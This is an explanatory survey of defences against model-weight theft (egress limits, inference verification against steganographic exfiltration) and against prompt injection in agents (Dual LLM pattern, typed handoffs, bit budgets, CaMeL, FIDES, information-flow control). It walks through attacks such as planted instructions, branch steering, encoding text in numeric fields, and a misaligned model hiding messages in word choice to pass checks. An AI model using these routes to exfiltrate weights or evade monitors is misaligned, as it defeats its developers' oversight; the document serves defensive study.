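Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to steal the weights before being detected, even after compromising its systems in other ways. It gave no figure for the limits, but reported that setting them had an immediate benefit because it forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

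The bandwidth limits were still in place in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It also said its security program was not designed to stop nation-states with novel attack methods or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. A security blog's account of the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the limits again. According to the blog, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have known gaps.

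At 1 megabyte a second, a thief needs a million seconds, or about 12 days, to steal one terabyte of model weights. At 10 kilobytes a second, it takes 100 million seconds, or about 3 years, by which time the model may be obsolete.

However, a developer can't set the limit below what its customers need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. If so, a thief could copy out the model in one day under a limit that just fits the traffic. These are rough guesses, and a reader who commented on the post put both figures at anywhere from 1 to 10 terabytes, with the traffic counted per data centre. A thief who took over all the outbound traffic would cut off every customer, which the developer would notice quickly, while one who used a tenth of it would need ten days.

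If each token takes 2 bytes, a limit of 10 kilobytes a second allows 5,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 100 simultaneous conversations using 50 tokens a second each. A small research team could work within this limit, but a public chatbot couldn't.

Restricting a server's outputs greatly reduces how much data it can send. A server that returned only a million three-way refund decisions a day would send about 200 kilobytes daily. At that rate, sending one terabyte would take nearly 14,000 years. These figures hold only if software outside the server strips everything but the decisions from its outgoing traffic.

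The developer can compress free-text answers before they reach the limit and expand them afterward. General-purpose compression reduces text to about a third of its size. A language model can do better because it predicts the next token well, and predictable tokens take few bits to store. On real chatbot conversations, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed the text to 18% of its original size with a standard model and 9% with versions adapted to particular subjects. Lowering the limit to match would extend the one-day delay to about 5 or 10 days. The ten-question method sometimes fails, but they estimate that it could extend the delay to 250 days if it always worked.

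Thieves can also compress the weights. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, found that compression designed for theft could make weights up to 16 times smaller with little loss of quality. Normal compression must keep a model quick to run, but a thief can accept a slow format and unpack the weights later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) examine the same threat in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. A developer should therefore base its output limit on the smallest copy of the model that would still be worth stealing, not on the size of the file on its servers.

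Bandwidth limits protect a model's exact weights much better than they protect its abilities. A thief may not need the weights, because distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities. According to the blog, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding or hacking. At 2,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts come to about 40 megabytes, which would take about 40 seconds to send under a limit of 1 megabyte a second.

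### Checking outputs by running the model again

An attacker can still use the traffic that a bandwidth limit allows to send out a model's weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, reduce how much an attacker can hide in that traffic. They assume that the attacker controls the inference server, the machine that runs the model for customers. The attacker uses steganography, hiding data in the wording of ordinary answers so that an accomplice posing as a customer can reconstruct the weights from them.

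The defence relies on the fact that a model's random choices are reproducible. When software samples a token, it uses numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer again. The check has three steps:

1. A trusted system logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server selects some of the logged answers at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them.
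3. At each position in an answer, it works out which tokens an honest server could have produced with that seed, and flags any others.

The checking server already has the whole answer, so it can process all positions at once instead of generating tokens one by one. Checking an answer therefore takes much less computing time than writing it.

If computers always did arithmetic in exactly the same way, only one token would be possible at each position, and the thief could hide nothing without risking detection. In practice, small rounding differences arise when a server handles different numbers of requests at once, and they occasionally change which token the software picks. This happened at about 2% of positions in the experiments. The checking server has to accept more than one token there, which gives the thief a choice. If *A_t* is the set of tokens it accepts at position *t*, and |*A_t*|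 is their number, then:

```
bits hidden in an answer ≤ the sum of log2 |A_t| over all positions t
```

A position where the checking server accepts n tokens can carry at most log2 n bits, so a position with one acceptable token carries none. In a 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000, the thief could use up to 16.6 bits per token without checks, or about 8,300 bits in total. If the server accepts two tokens at 10 positions and one everywhere else, the total falls to 10 bits, about 0.1% of the unchecked amount.

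The measured reduction was smaller because the check sometimes gives correctly sampled tokens low scores. In tests with the largest model, about 0.1% of them got the worst possible score. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a low-scoring token more leniently if it is among the model's top few choices, such as the top 8. A thief can convey at most 3 bits per token by choosing among eight options, compared with 16.6 by choosing from the whole vocabulary.

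The experiments covered four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checks left a thief less than 0.5% of the original capacity, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. At the higher rate, staff would have 100 times as many false alarms to investigate.

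The table applies this slowdown and the 16-fold compression that Brown and Mazeika reported to a one-terabyte model. Its figures depend on both results holding for a model much larger than any of the four tested.

| Outbound limit | Limit alone | Thief compresses the weights | Developer checks outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte a day | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 200 days | 13 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 17 hours | 6 years | 5 months |
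| 10 kilobytes a second | 3 years | 10 weeks | 630 years | 40 years |

The times in the last two columns apply to a thief who stays within what the checks accept. A thief who ignores the checks can go faster, but the developer should then see the mismatches and respond.

The guarantee also requires that the logs and the checking server be secure and that the attacker be unable to predict which answers the server will select. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues assume that no information leaks through timing or other side channels. They leave open how much an attacker could gain by choosing prompts that produce unusually many positions with more than one acceptable token.

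The checks establish that an answer came from the right weights, so they catch a tampered server. A larger gap is that they miss a misaligned model that has learned to hide messages in its choice of words. The trusted copy will make the same choices, so the answer will pass.

Anthropic has begun to use the technique. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it said it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building the prototype, the company began adding digital signatures to all its internal token traffic so that it could detect unauthorised changes. The signatures had so far caught one harmless fault. The company also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

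## Typed handoffs between the model that reads and the model that acts

The refund assistant makes one kind of decision, but an email assistant has to read messages from strangers and also send replies, move files and book meetings. An instruction planted in one message could make it misuse any of those tools. One remedy is to have one model read the messages and another use the tools, and to restrict what the first can pass to the second.

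### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed that a quarantined model should read untrusted text but have no tools. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never sees the untrusted text. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, carries material between them under placeholder names. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are:

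1. The privileged model asks for the latest email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

The privileged model sees only the two names. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, neither model has to recognise the attack. The quarantined model may try to follow the order, but it cannot delete anything, and the privileged model, which can, never sees its summary.

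The user does see the summary, however, and Willison warned that a planted instruction could turn it into a message that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website. He also worried that one mistake in the controller's code could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. He later welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, for fixing a flaw in his design.

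### When the content decides the action

Sealed variables work well when the user's request already determines what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an email address in an untrusted document and sends a message to that address. The privileged model can plan both steps without receiving the address.

The privileged model can't plan a step that depends on the content of text it can't read. Suppose a shop gives its assistant tools for refunding an order, sending a replacement and arranging a collection. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for another one. The privileged model has no basis for choosing a tool, because its input shows only that `$VAR1` holds a message.

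*Trident* (2026) presents a defence for agents doing what it calls data-dependent tasks, in which the agent can't know which tools it needs until something has read the data. In its main example, a user's manager has forwarded an email from a caterer, and the user tells the agent to carry out the request in the email and pay from the team account. The email might contain an invoice, a question or both.

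Willison had already allowed an exception for a quarantined model that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because ordinary software can check that its answer is one of them and pass it on. For the broken lamp, an enum with the values "refund", "replacement", "collection" and "other" would be enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to a search for invoices. A separate model reads each file and answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice, and the agent emails the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but it can't change the answer for any other file.

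### Which types may cross

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, extended this exception into a general method, type-directed privilege separation. The quarantined model may pass the privileged model four types of value:

- **Integers**, which they say can't convey a command because a command needs some free text.
- **Floating-point numbers**, which can have a fractional part but are still only numbers.
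- **Booleans**, which are true or false and so do the same work as 1 and 0.
- **Enums**, whose choices the developer writes in advance, so that an attacker can pick one but can't add any.

The quarantined model can't send free text for the privileged model to read, but the privileged model can still pass that text along as a sealed variable. A typed handoff may contain several fields, including lists up to a maximum length, as long as every value has one of the four types. The privileged model can send anything to the quarantined model, because the quarantined model can't act on it.

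The choices in an enum have to come from a trusted source. If the shop's software built the list from the subject lines of incoming emails, an attacker could write an instruction as a subject line, and the quarantined model could pass it to the model that acts just by selecting it.

### Three trials

Jacob and colleagues built three agents that the original Dual LLM pattern could not support. They built two versions of each, one ordinary and one with a typed handoff. The bug-fixing figures come from a later revision of the paper.

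| Agent | Model | Utility without handoff | Utility with handoff | Attack success without handoff | Attack success with handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

**Shopping.** The agent had to find and buy a product that matched a request, such as a shirt in a certain colour below a certain price. The trial used WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products and 500 test requests. WebShop has no customer reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o. In one review of the right product, they planted an instruction to leave the page and buy something else. In the protected version, a quarantined model turned each review into two integers, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for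 how relevant it was. The privileged model received only the number of reviews and the median of each score.

The researchers ran every request five times and counted it as completed if the agent earned full marks in three runs. The protected agent completed 112 requests and the ordinary one 109, so the handoff did no measurable harm. But the marks depend on whether the product fits the request, so an agent could earn full marks without reading any reviews. The result is therefore little evidence of what a shopper would lose if an agent saw two scores instead of the reviews.

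**Calendar.** The agent arranged a meeting with another person by email. The researchers created calendars for 200 fictional people, paired them up, and put a secret code in the description of every event. A malicious correspondent asked the agent for the whole calendar, and the attack succeeded if the code appeared in any email the agent sent. In the protected version, the quarantined model read the emails and passed on a list of proposed times, each chosen from the week's one-hour slots. It kept the meeting's topic and video link in a sealed variable, which the software copied into the calendar at the end. Only the privileged model, which never saw the emails, could see the calendar.

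The ordinary agent leaked the code in 63 of 100 conversations and the protected agent in none. The test did not count smaller leaks. For example, an agent that proposes meeting times reveals to its correspondent when the user is free, regardless of which types the handoff allows.

In the bug-fixing trial, the agent had to repair real software from a written bug report. The 180 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test set, and a repair counted as correct if the software then passed the task's tests. The researchers added a sentence to each report asking the agent to create an unrelated file. The attack succeeded if the finished repair included that file.

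In the protected version, the quarantined model read the report and a read-only copy of the code. It passed on the type of bug, chosen from 52 categories, and the regions of code involved, each labeled with one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug". Ordinary software checked these values. The privileged model, which never saw the report, then edited the code near those regions and ran the tests. This design stopped the attack, which had worked on 178 of the 180 tasks, but correct repairs fell from 123 to 81.

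This was the only trial that lost utility, because it was the only one where the agent needed information that the permitted types could not hold. A proposed meeting time is one choice from a list, so converting it to an enum loses nothing. A bug report explains what the software does, what it should do and how to reproduce the fault. If the privileged model receives only a category and some line numbers, it knows where to look but has to work out the correct behaviour itself. Jacob and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that a stronger model would recover some of the loss. They also needed considerable testing to find a handoff that worked this well.

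The zeros in the last column mostly follow from the design. Each trial used one fixed attack text, meant to make an agent follow a written order. The software blocks free text, so the order can't reach the privileged model, however well it is written. The trials confirm that the code had no obvious leak, which is useful given Willison's worry about the controller. They don't show how the agents would fare against an attacker who knew about the handoff and tried to make the quarantined model fill it with harmful values.

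### Typed questions during the task

Jacob and colleagues had to settle each handoff before the agent started work. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lets the privileged model request information as it works. The agent browses websites that show their own menus and buttons alongside reviews, comments and other text from strangers. Software replaces the strangers' text with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. To learn about a hidden comment, the agent sends the quarantined model a question and the required answer type, which can be a Boolean, an integer, a floating-point number, a date or an enum.

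On ten websites built for the test, agents using three different models completed about as many tasks as they did with the full page visible, even when the task required hidden text. The cost rose by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and the kind of task. On GitLab, a site where programmers share code, the agents solved most of the tasks they had solved before but failed when the answer had to be free text, as in "What new feature is this issue requesting?" When the quarantined model was allowed to return text that a user had approved, the agents could solve those tasks again.

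The researchers also planted instructions for 12 harmful goals, such as deleting a project. For each goal, a second model had up to five rounds to try to improve the attack against the unprotected agent. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time without the defence and never with it. When the researchers mistakenly left only the element containing the attack unmasked, the rate with the defence rose to 6%. The guarantee therefore holds only if every piece of untrusted text is labelled correctly, and either the website's owner or another model has to supply those labels.

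### Can numbers carry an instruction?

The argument for typed handoffs is that a prompt injection needs an instruction, and the permitted types can't express one, so an injection can't reach the privileged model.

The claim about types is false if taken literally. Computers store letters as numbers, so a long enough list of integers can spell out any sentence, and a capable model might notice. Whether a particular handoff could carry a sentence this way depends on how much data it can hold and on what the software does with the values.

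The capacity of the bug-fixing handoff is easy to estimate. Suppose it contains one bug category and ten regions of code. Each region has a file number, a first line, a last line and a role. Suppose also that the repository has 5,000 files of 2,000 lines each, and that the software rejects any number that doesn't match a real file or line. The fields then have these capacities:

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
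|---|---|---|
| Bug category | 52 | 5.7 |
| File number | 5,000 | 12.3 |
| First line | 2,000 | 11.0 |
| Last line | 2,000 | 11.0 |
| Role of the region | 8 | 3.0 |

```
one region  = 12.3 + 11.0 + 11.0 + 3.0 ≈ 37.2 bits
ten regions = 10 × 37.2 + 5.7          ≈ 378 bits
378 bits / 8 bits per character        ≈ 47 characters
```

The true figure is about 10 bits lower, since the last line of a region can't come before the first. The attack sentence in the trial had about 170 characters, but a blunter instruction could fit into 47, so capacity alone doesn't rule one out.

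It would still be very hard for an attacker to deliver a hidden message this way. The privileged model receives what looks like a list of locations in the source code, and its instructions tell it to treat them that way. To read them as text, it would have to guess that they were encoded and work out the encoding, and the attacker has no way to send it the key. The software also looks up each file number and gives the model the name of a real file, so the model may never work with the original number.

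This reasoning weakens as the handoff grows. With 100 regions, the same fields could carry about 3,700 bits, or 466 characters. That is enough for detailed instructions and leaves room to make the pattern obvious. A typed handoff therefore needs a cap on the length of its lists.

Short strings are riskier than numbers with the same capacity, because a model can read them without a key to decode them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a programming agent that sees untrusted code only as a formal list of its functions, with names of at most 30 characters. A name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry about 179 bits. That is less than half as much as the bug-fixing handoff, but the 30 characters can be plain English, so the researchers say only that an injection is unlikely to survive the formatting. They make a stronger claim about a medical chatbot that records symptoms without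 any open-ended text, whose format they say "leaves no room for prompt injection".

A number can also lead the privileged model to an instruction stored somewhere else. In the bug-fixing design, the handoff specifies which files the privileged model should open. Jacob and colleagues defend against text in bug reports and comments, but their design depends on the code itself being safe to read. If an attacker has already added a file containing an instruction, a bug report could get the quarantined model to send that file's number, which takes only about 12 bits. A developer using typed handoffs therefore also has to check that every item a value can refer to is trusted.

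### A budget for the whole task

An agent that can ask an unlimited number of typed questions can reconstruct free text from the answers. For example, it could ask for a hidden comment one letter at a time, each as an enum with 26 choices. Every answer would have a permitted type, but the agent would still receive the full text of any instruction planted in the comment.

*Trident* prevents this with a monitor, which is ordinary software that checks every question. It rejects requests for the text itself. For other questions, it deducts the answer's capacity in bits from a budget that the administrator sets before the task starts. In the catering example, asking whether the email contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and asking which of three approved suppliers sent it uses 1.58 bits. A list's length and order use additional bits if the schema doesn't fix them. A second budget covers feedback, such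 as whether a tool call succeeded, because an attacker may be able to influence that too.

The two budgets limit how many different courses the agent's work can take:

```
possible courses of action ≤ 2^(β + σ)

β = budget for answers, in bits
σ = budget for feedback, in bits
```

The computer-checked proof holds the user's request and decisions and the models' random choices fixed. The agent's next step can then depend on the attacker only through the answers and feedback the agent has received, and there are at most 2^(β + σ) possible sequences of those. If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the agent's actions, which is the guarantee of the original Dual LLM pattern.

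In tests on 45 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, the typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. In nearly all of these tasks, part of the plan depended on untrusted text. These totals are far below what the bug-fixing handoff can carry, but they still give only a weak guarantee. With 20 bits for answers and 5 for feedback, there are about 34 million possible courses of action, and an attacker needs only one of them to be harmful.

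A separate set of rules, fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, determines which tool calls it may make and which need the user's approval. In the tests, the budgets were too large to have any effect, so the results come from these rules, the user's decisions and keeping untrusted text away from the privileged model. In about 93% of the attacked runs, that model never proposed the attacker's action, so the rules had nothing to block. Attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs if the user approved every request. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, which Jacob and colleagues had not tried, were also tested, and the best of these succeeded 10% of the time with GPT-4.1. None succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, though a real user would sometimes miss one. With GPT-4.1, capping each budget at 32 bits would have cut successful attacks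 from 4.1% to an estimated 3.1% and completed tasks from 54% to an estimated 49%.

### Misleading the model without instructing it

The argument also assumes that an injection needs an instruction. Injections often include one, but it only has to work on the quarantined model. A customer's message could instruct that model to report a broken lamp as a lost parcel. The privileged model would then receive a valid enum value and send a replacement without seeing the instruction.

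An attacker can sometimes misuse an agent without giving it any instructions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes branch steering, an attack on agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. An isolated model writes the plan before the agent opens any page, so the plan includes alternatives for what the page might show. The shop's plan might be to check the tracking page and refund the customer if the parcel is lost. An attacker who can change the page can make the parcel appear lost and trigger the refund, and every step the agent takes will be part of the approved plan.

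*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated tasks that included bank transfers and changes to patients' medication. Out of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against one based on the Dual LLM pattern, so isolating the planner gave almost no protection against these attacks. The agents did not use Jacob and colleagues' handoffs, but a condition such as "the parcel is lost" is in effect a Boolean passed from the model that reads to the plan the agent follows.

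Jacob and colleagues accept that an attacker could fill a handoff with misleading information, and say this is arguably distinct from prompt injection. Under that definition, their argument shows only that the privileged model won't receive an attacker's orders, provided the handoff is small and refers only to trusted material. The model may still do what the attacker wants because the handoff contains false information.

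Zingrillo and colleagues' own defence doesn't stop an attacker from manipulating the condition, but it limits what the agent can do as a result. Before the agent starts, the planner attaches rules to each alternative in the plan, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send. Software then checks every outgoing request against the rules for the alternative in use. With these checks, none of the attacks in their test set succeeded, and the agent still completed 97% of its normal tasks. For the shop, such a rule could restrict the refund to the price and card in the order record. A forged tracking page could then trigger one refund, but the money could not go to someone else.

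## Tracking where each value came from

Sending every refund to the card in the order record is safe because of where that card number comes from. A card number in the customer's message would have the same format, so a schema that checks only format would accept it too. Email addresses raise the same problem. If the shop tells an assistant to send a contract to the address in a supplier's latest email, anyone who can forge that email can put in their own address, and it would pass a format check.

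An enum of approved addresses would stop this, but only if the shop knows every address in advance. Otherwise its software has to track where each address came from. It can do this with provenance labels, which record whether a value's source is trusted and who may see the value. Ordinary software attaches the labels, updates them as the agent works and checks them before each tool call. This is a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s.

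### Trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for trust and another for secrecy. In the simplest version, a value is either trusted or untrusted, and its secrecy label lists the people who may read it. When software combines several values, the result gets the strictest label of each kind:

```
trust of the result   = trusted only if every part is trusted
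readers of the result = the people who may read every part
```

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are allowed to read an order record, and Ben, Carla and Dev are allowed to read a customer's complaint. Only Ben and Carla can then read a summary of both. If the complaint is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

Tracking is stricter for language models than for ordinary programs, because software can't reliably tell which parts of a model's input affected its output. Costa and colleagues therefore give each output the combined label of everything in the conversation. Once an agent has read a single email from a stranger, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

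Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules:

- **Trust:** a consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the call and all its inputs are trusted.
- **Secrecy:** a tool may send out data only if everyone who will receive it is among its permitted readers.

The secrecy rule limits what an attacker can learn, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself, since a planted instruction could still make the agent delete files. A developer can allow an exception when the call is trusted. If nothing untrusted has affected the agent, a decision to send a private file to an outsider presumably reflects what the user asked for.

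### Adding types to the labels

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these checks into an agent called FIDES. A planner model chooses the tool calls, and FIDES keeps the planner's conversation trusted for as long as possible. It uses placeholders and a quarantined model, as in the Dual LLM pattern, but hides a value only if showing it would make the conversation's label stricter. For example, the planner might see the date and amount of a bank transaction, with a placeholder in place of the description that a stranger wrote.

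A hidden value keeps its own label when the planner uses it as an input, so a trusted call can have an untrusted input, and a policy can treat each input differently. For an email tool, the shop could require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body, such as a summary of a web page. This rule would block the forged supplier's address even though its format is valid.

The planner sometimes has to see part of a hidden value to decide what to do next. FIDES handles this by adding the value's type to its label and ordering the types by capacity:

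```
Boolean < enum < string
```

A policy can accept an untrusted Boolean where it would reject an untrusted string. Constrained decoding restricts the quarantined model's output to the type the planner requested, so the type label is reliable.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read the last three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The work takes five steps:

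1. The planner calls the email tool. FIDES hides the emails behind a placeholder, so the conversation stays trusted.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and requires a Boolean. FIDES hides the answer too.
3. The planner reveals the answer, which is "true". Its conversation is now untrusted, but only up to a Boolean.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants, which stay hidden.
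5. The planner creates the event, using the placeholder for the details.

Under the strict trust rule, the software would block step 5, because an untrusted value affected the decision to create the event. A type-based policy can allow the step, since untrusted text contributed only one bit to that decision. But the event's details also come from the emails, so an attacker can still choose the date and the guests. That may be acceptable for a calendar entry, but a payment would need a stricter rule for its inputs.

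The ordering also doesn't track the total number of bits. Combining two labels keeps the larger type, so ten Boolean answers are still labeled Boolean when combined, even though they carry 10 bits. A developer would need something like the bit budgets in *Trident* to limit the total.

### The AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, using GPT-4o and an attack text that names the agent's own tools. The basic agent, with no defence, carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. A tool filter, an existing defence in which the model first discards the tools it doesn't expect to need, reduced this to 20. FIDES with its policy checks turned off allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner from revealing hidden text and then acting on it.

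The researchers reviewed each case and found that no attack succeeded with the checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scorer still recorded three successes against FIDES, but some of its tests count an attempted tool call even if the policy blocks it. Adding the same checks to the basic agent also stopped every attack, so hiding text selectively mainly helps the agent complete more tasks under the checks.

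The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The averages give each of the four suites equal weight.

| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
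| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, basic, checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES, checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

With the checks applied, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16 points more using o1, a stronger reasoning model. But it completed 34 points fewer than an agent with no protection using GPT-4o, and 23 points fewer using o1.

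Some of this loss came from the model's mistakes, such as confusing placeholder names. GPT-4o did especially badly on travel tasks, where the policies rarely interfered with the basic agent, and o1 recovered most of the difference. Other failures were intended, since many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule forbids.

Three features of the test limit how far the zero result applies to a real system. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. They also loosened the trust rule so that it checked the call but ignored the labels of its inputs. That version would allow a payment to an account number from a stranger's email, provided the planner never revealed the number. Finally, the attacks use text that instructs the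 agent, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who only supplies a false number.

Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the agent they tested because they thought most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so they did not measure the effect of the type ordering they argued for. The ordering would probably matter most on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. They classified 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks this way, but only 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

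### CaMeL: a plan written as code

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which tracks values through a program instead of a conversation. Willison wrote that it was an advance after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution to prompt injection.

In CaMeL, the privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted text arrives. For a request to send a customer their receipt at a new address, the plan might be:

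```
messages = read_messages(order=1182)
address  = ask_quarantined("Find the new email address", messages)
receipt  = get_receipt(order=1182)
send_email(to=address, body=receipt)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and these tags are called capabilities in CaMeL. Here `address` comes from the customer's messages through the quarantined model, so it is untrusted. `receipt` comes from the shop's database, and only the shop and the customer on record may read it.

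Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter passes the call and its capabilities to a policy, a short Python function that returns "allow" or "deny". The shop's policy could deny any email to an untrusted address. Although a planted instruction can't add a line to the plan, it can change the value of `address`, and the policy is meant to catch that change.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, measured how these policies affect task completion. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of the 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. With a second model, MiMo-v2.5, completed runs fell from 34 to 18. The margins of error are wide because there were so few tasks, but the drop is similar to the one Costa and colleagues found for their basic agent.

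In 97 of the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks in the same tests, the attack needed a tool call that would normally never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance was usually enough to stop it. Labels and policies matter mainly for the other 47. Two of the 97 attacks still succeeded with the policies off. The user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions, and the model wrote a plan with a branch for every available tool, so the file's contents determined which tool the agent called.

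### What an observer can infer

Labels follow data from one place to another, but an agent can also reveal a secret through its choice of action. Suppose the shop keeps a confidential fraud score for each customer, and its agent emails a standard voucher to everyone with a low score. The email doesn't contain the score, but a customer who knows the rule and gets no voucher can infer that their score is high.

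Costa and colleagues prove that their checks can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data but allows this kind of inference. Noninterference is a stronger property that rules out both. If *d1* and *d2* are two versions of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets, the properties are:

```
explicit secrecy: g(d1) and g(d2) have the same public results
                  g = the sequence of actions the agent took

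noninterference:  run(d1) and run(d2) have the same public results
                  run = the whole task, including the choice of actions
```

For the voucher, *g* is "send the standard email", which has the same result whatever the score is, so explicit secrecy holds. Noninterference fails because the full run sends an email for one score and not for another.

Costa and colleagues thought noninterference would be too restrictive because, in effect, an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool with publicly visible results. Their proof treats the model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing.

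*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outsider can exploit this gap by giving an agent a list of real and invented facts about a person and asking it to clean up the list. The agent writes nothing private, but the entries it refuses to delete reveal which facts are real. On an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of the private items despite a defence that prompts the model to check for privacy violations.

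The paper's own system, FlowSeal, reduced the leak to zero in that test. It labels private records by owner and intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data. To check whether an output discloses a protected record, it uses a separate model that has no access to the conversation. Software determines when this check runs, but the result still depends on a model's judgement.

### Proving noninterference

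Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for agents written in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language they designed. The proof covers every program in the language, including agents that generate and run new code. They used the proof assistant Lean to check both the proof and the interpreter that calls the model.

Models choose tokens partly at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of visible results instead of single outputs. It also allows a small leak through whether a run finishes, since a policy check may stop it. If two runs differ only in their secrets, the total variation distance between their visible results has this limit:

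```
distance ≤ (u1 + u2) / 2

u1, u2 = the chance that each run fails to finish
```

If one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the distance is at most 0.03.

Such leaks can add up over repeated runs, as Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. When a policy stops a CaMeL plan, a retry loop outside the interpreter starts another attempt. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and labels don't carry over between attempts, so a program could extract the whole secret over many attempts. Garby and colleagues also found a leak inside the interpreter. CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter only when the program changes the variable. If a program leaves a public variable unchanged exactly when a bank balance is high, the unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but its label stays public.

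The LLMbda calculus avoids the first problem by keeping the retry loop inside the language. Garby and colleagues' banking agent, Randori, corrects its plan in a simulated account, where nothing is secret or untrusted, before running it on the real one.

Strict tracking would make some legitimate tasks impossible, so the language has an `endorse` command that marks an untrusted value as trusted. For example, an agent could have a quarantined model sort an email into one of eight categories and then endorse the answer, so an attacker would have at most 3 bits of influence. The type ordering in FIDES serves the same purpose, but in this language each exception is a command that a reviewer can find in the code. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't cause secrets to leak.

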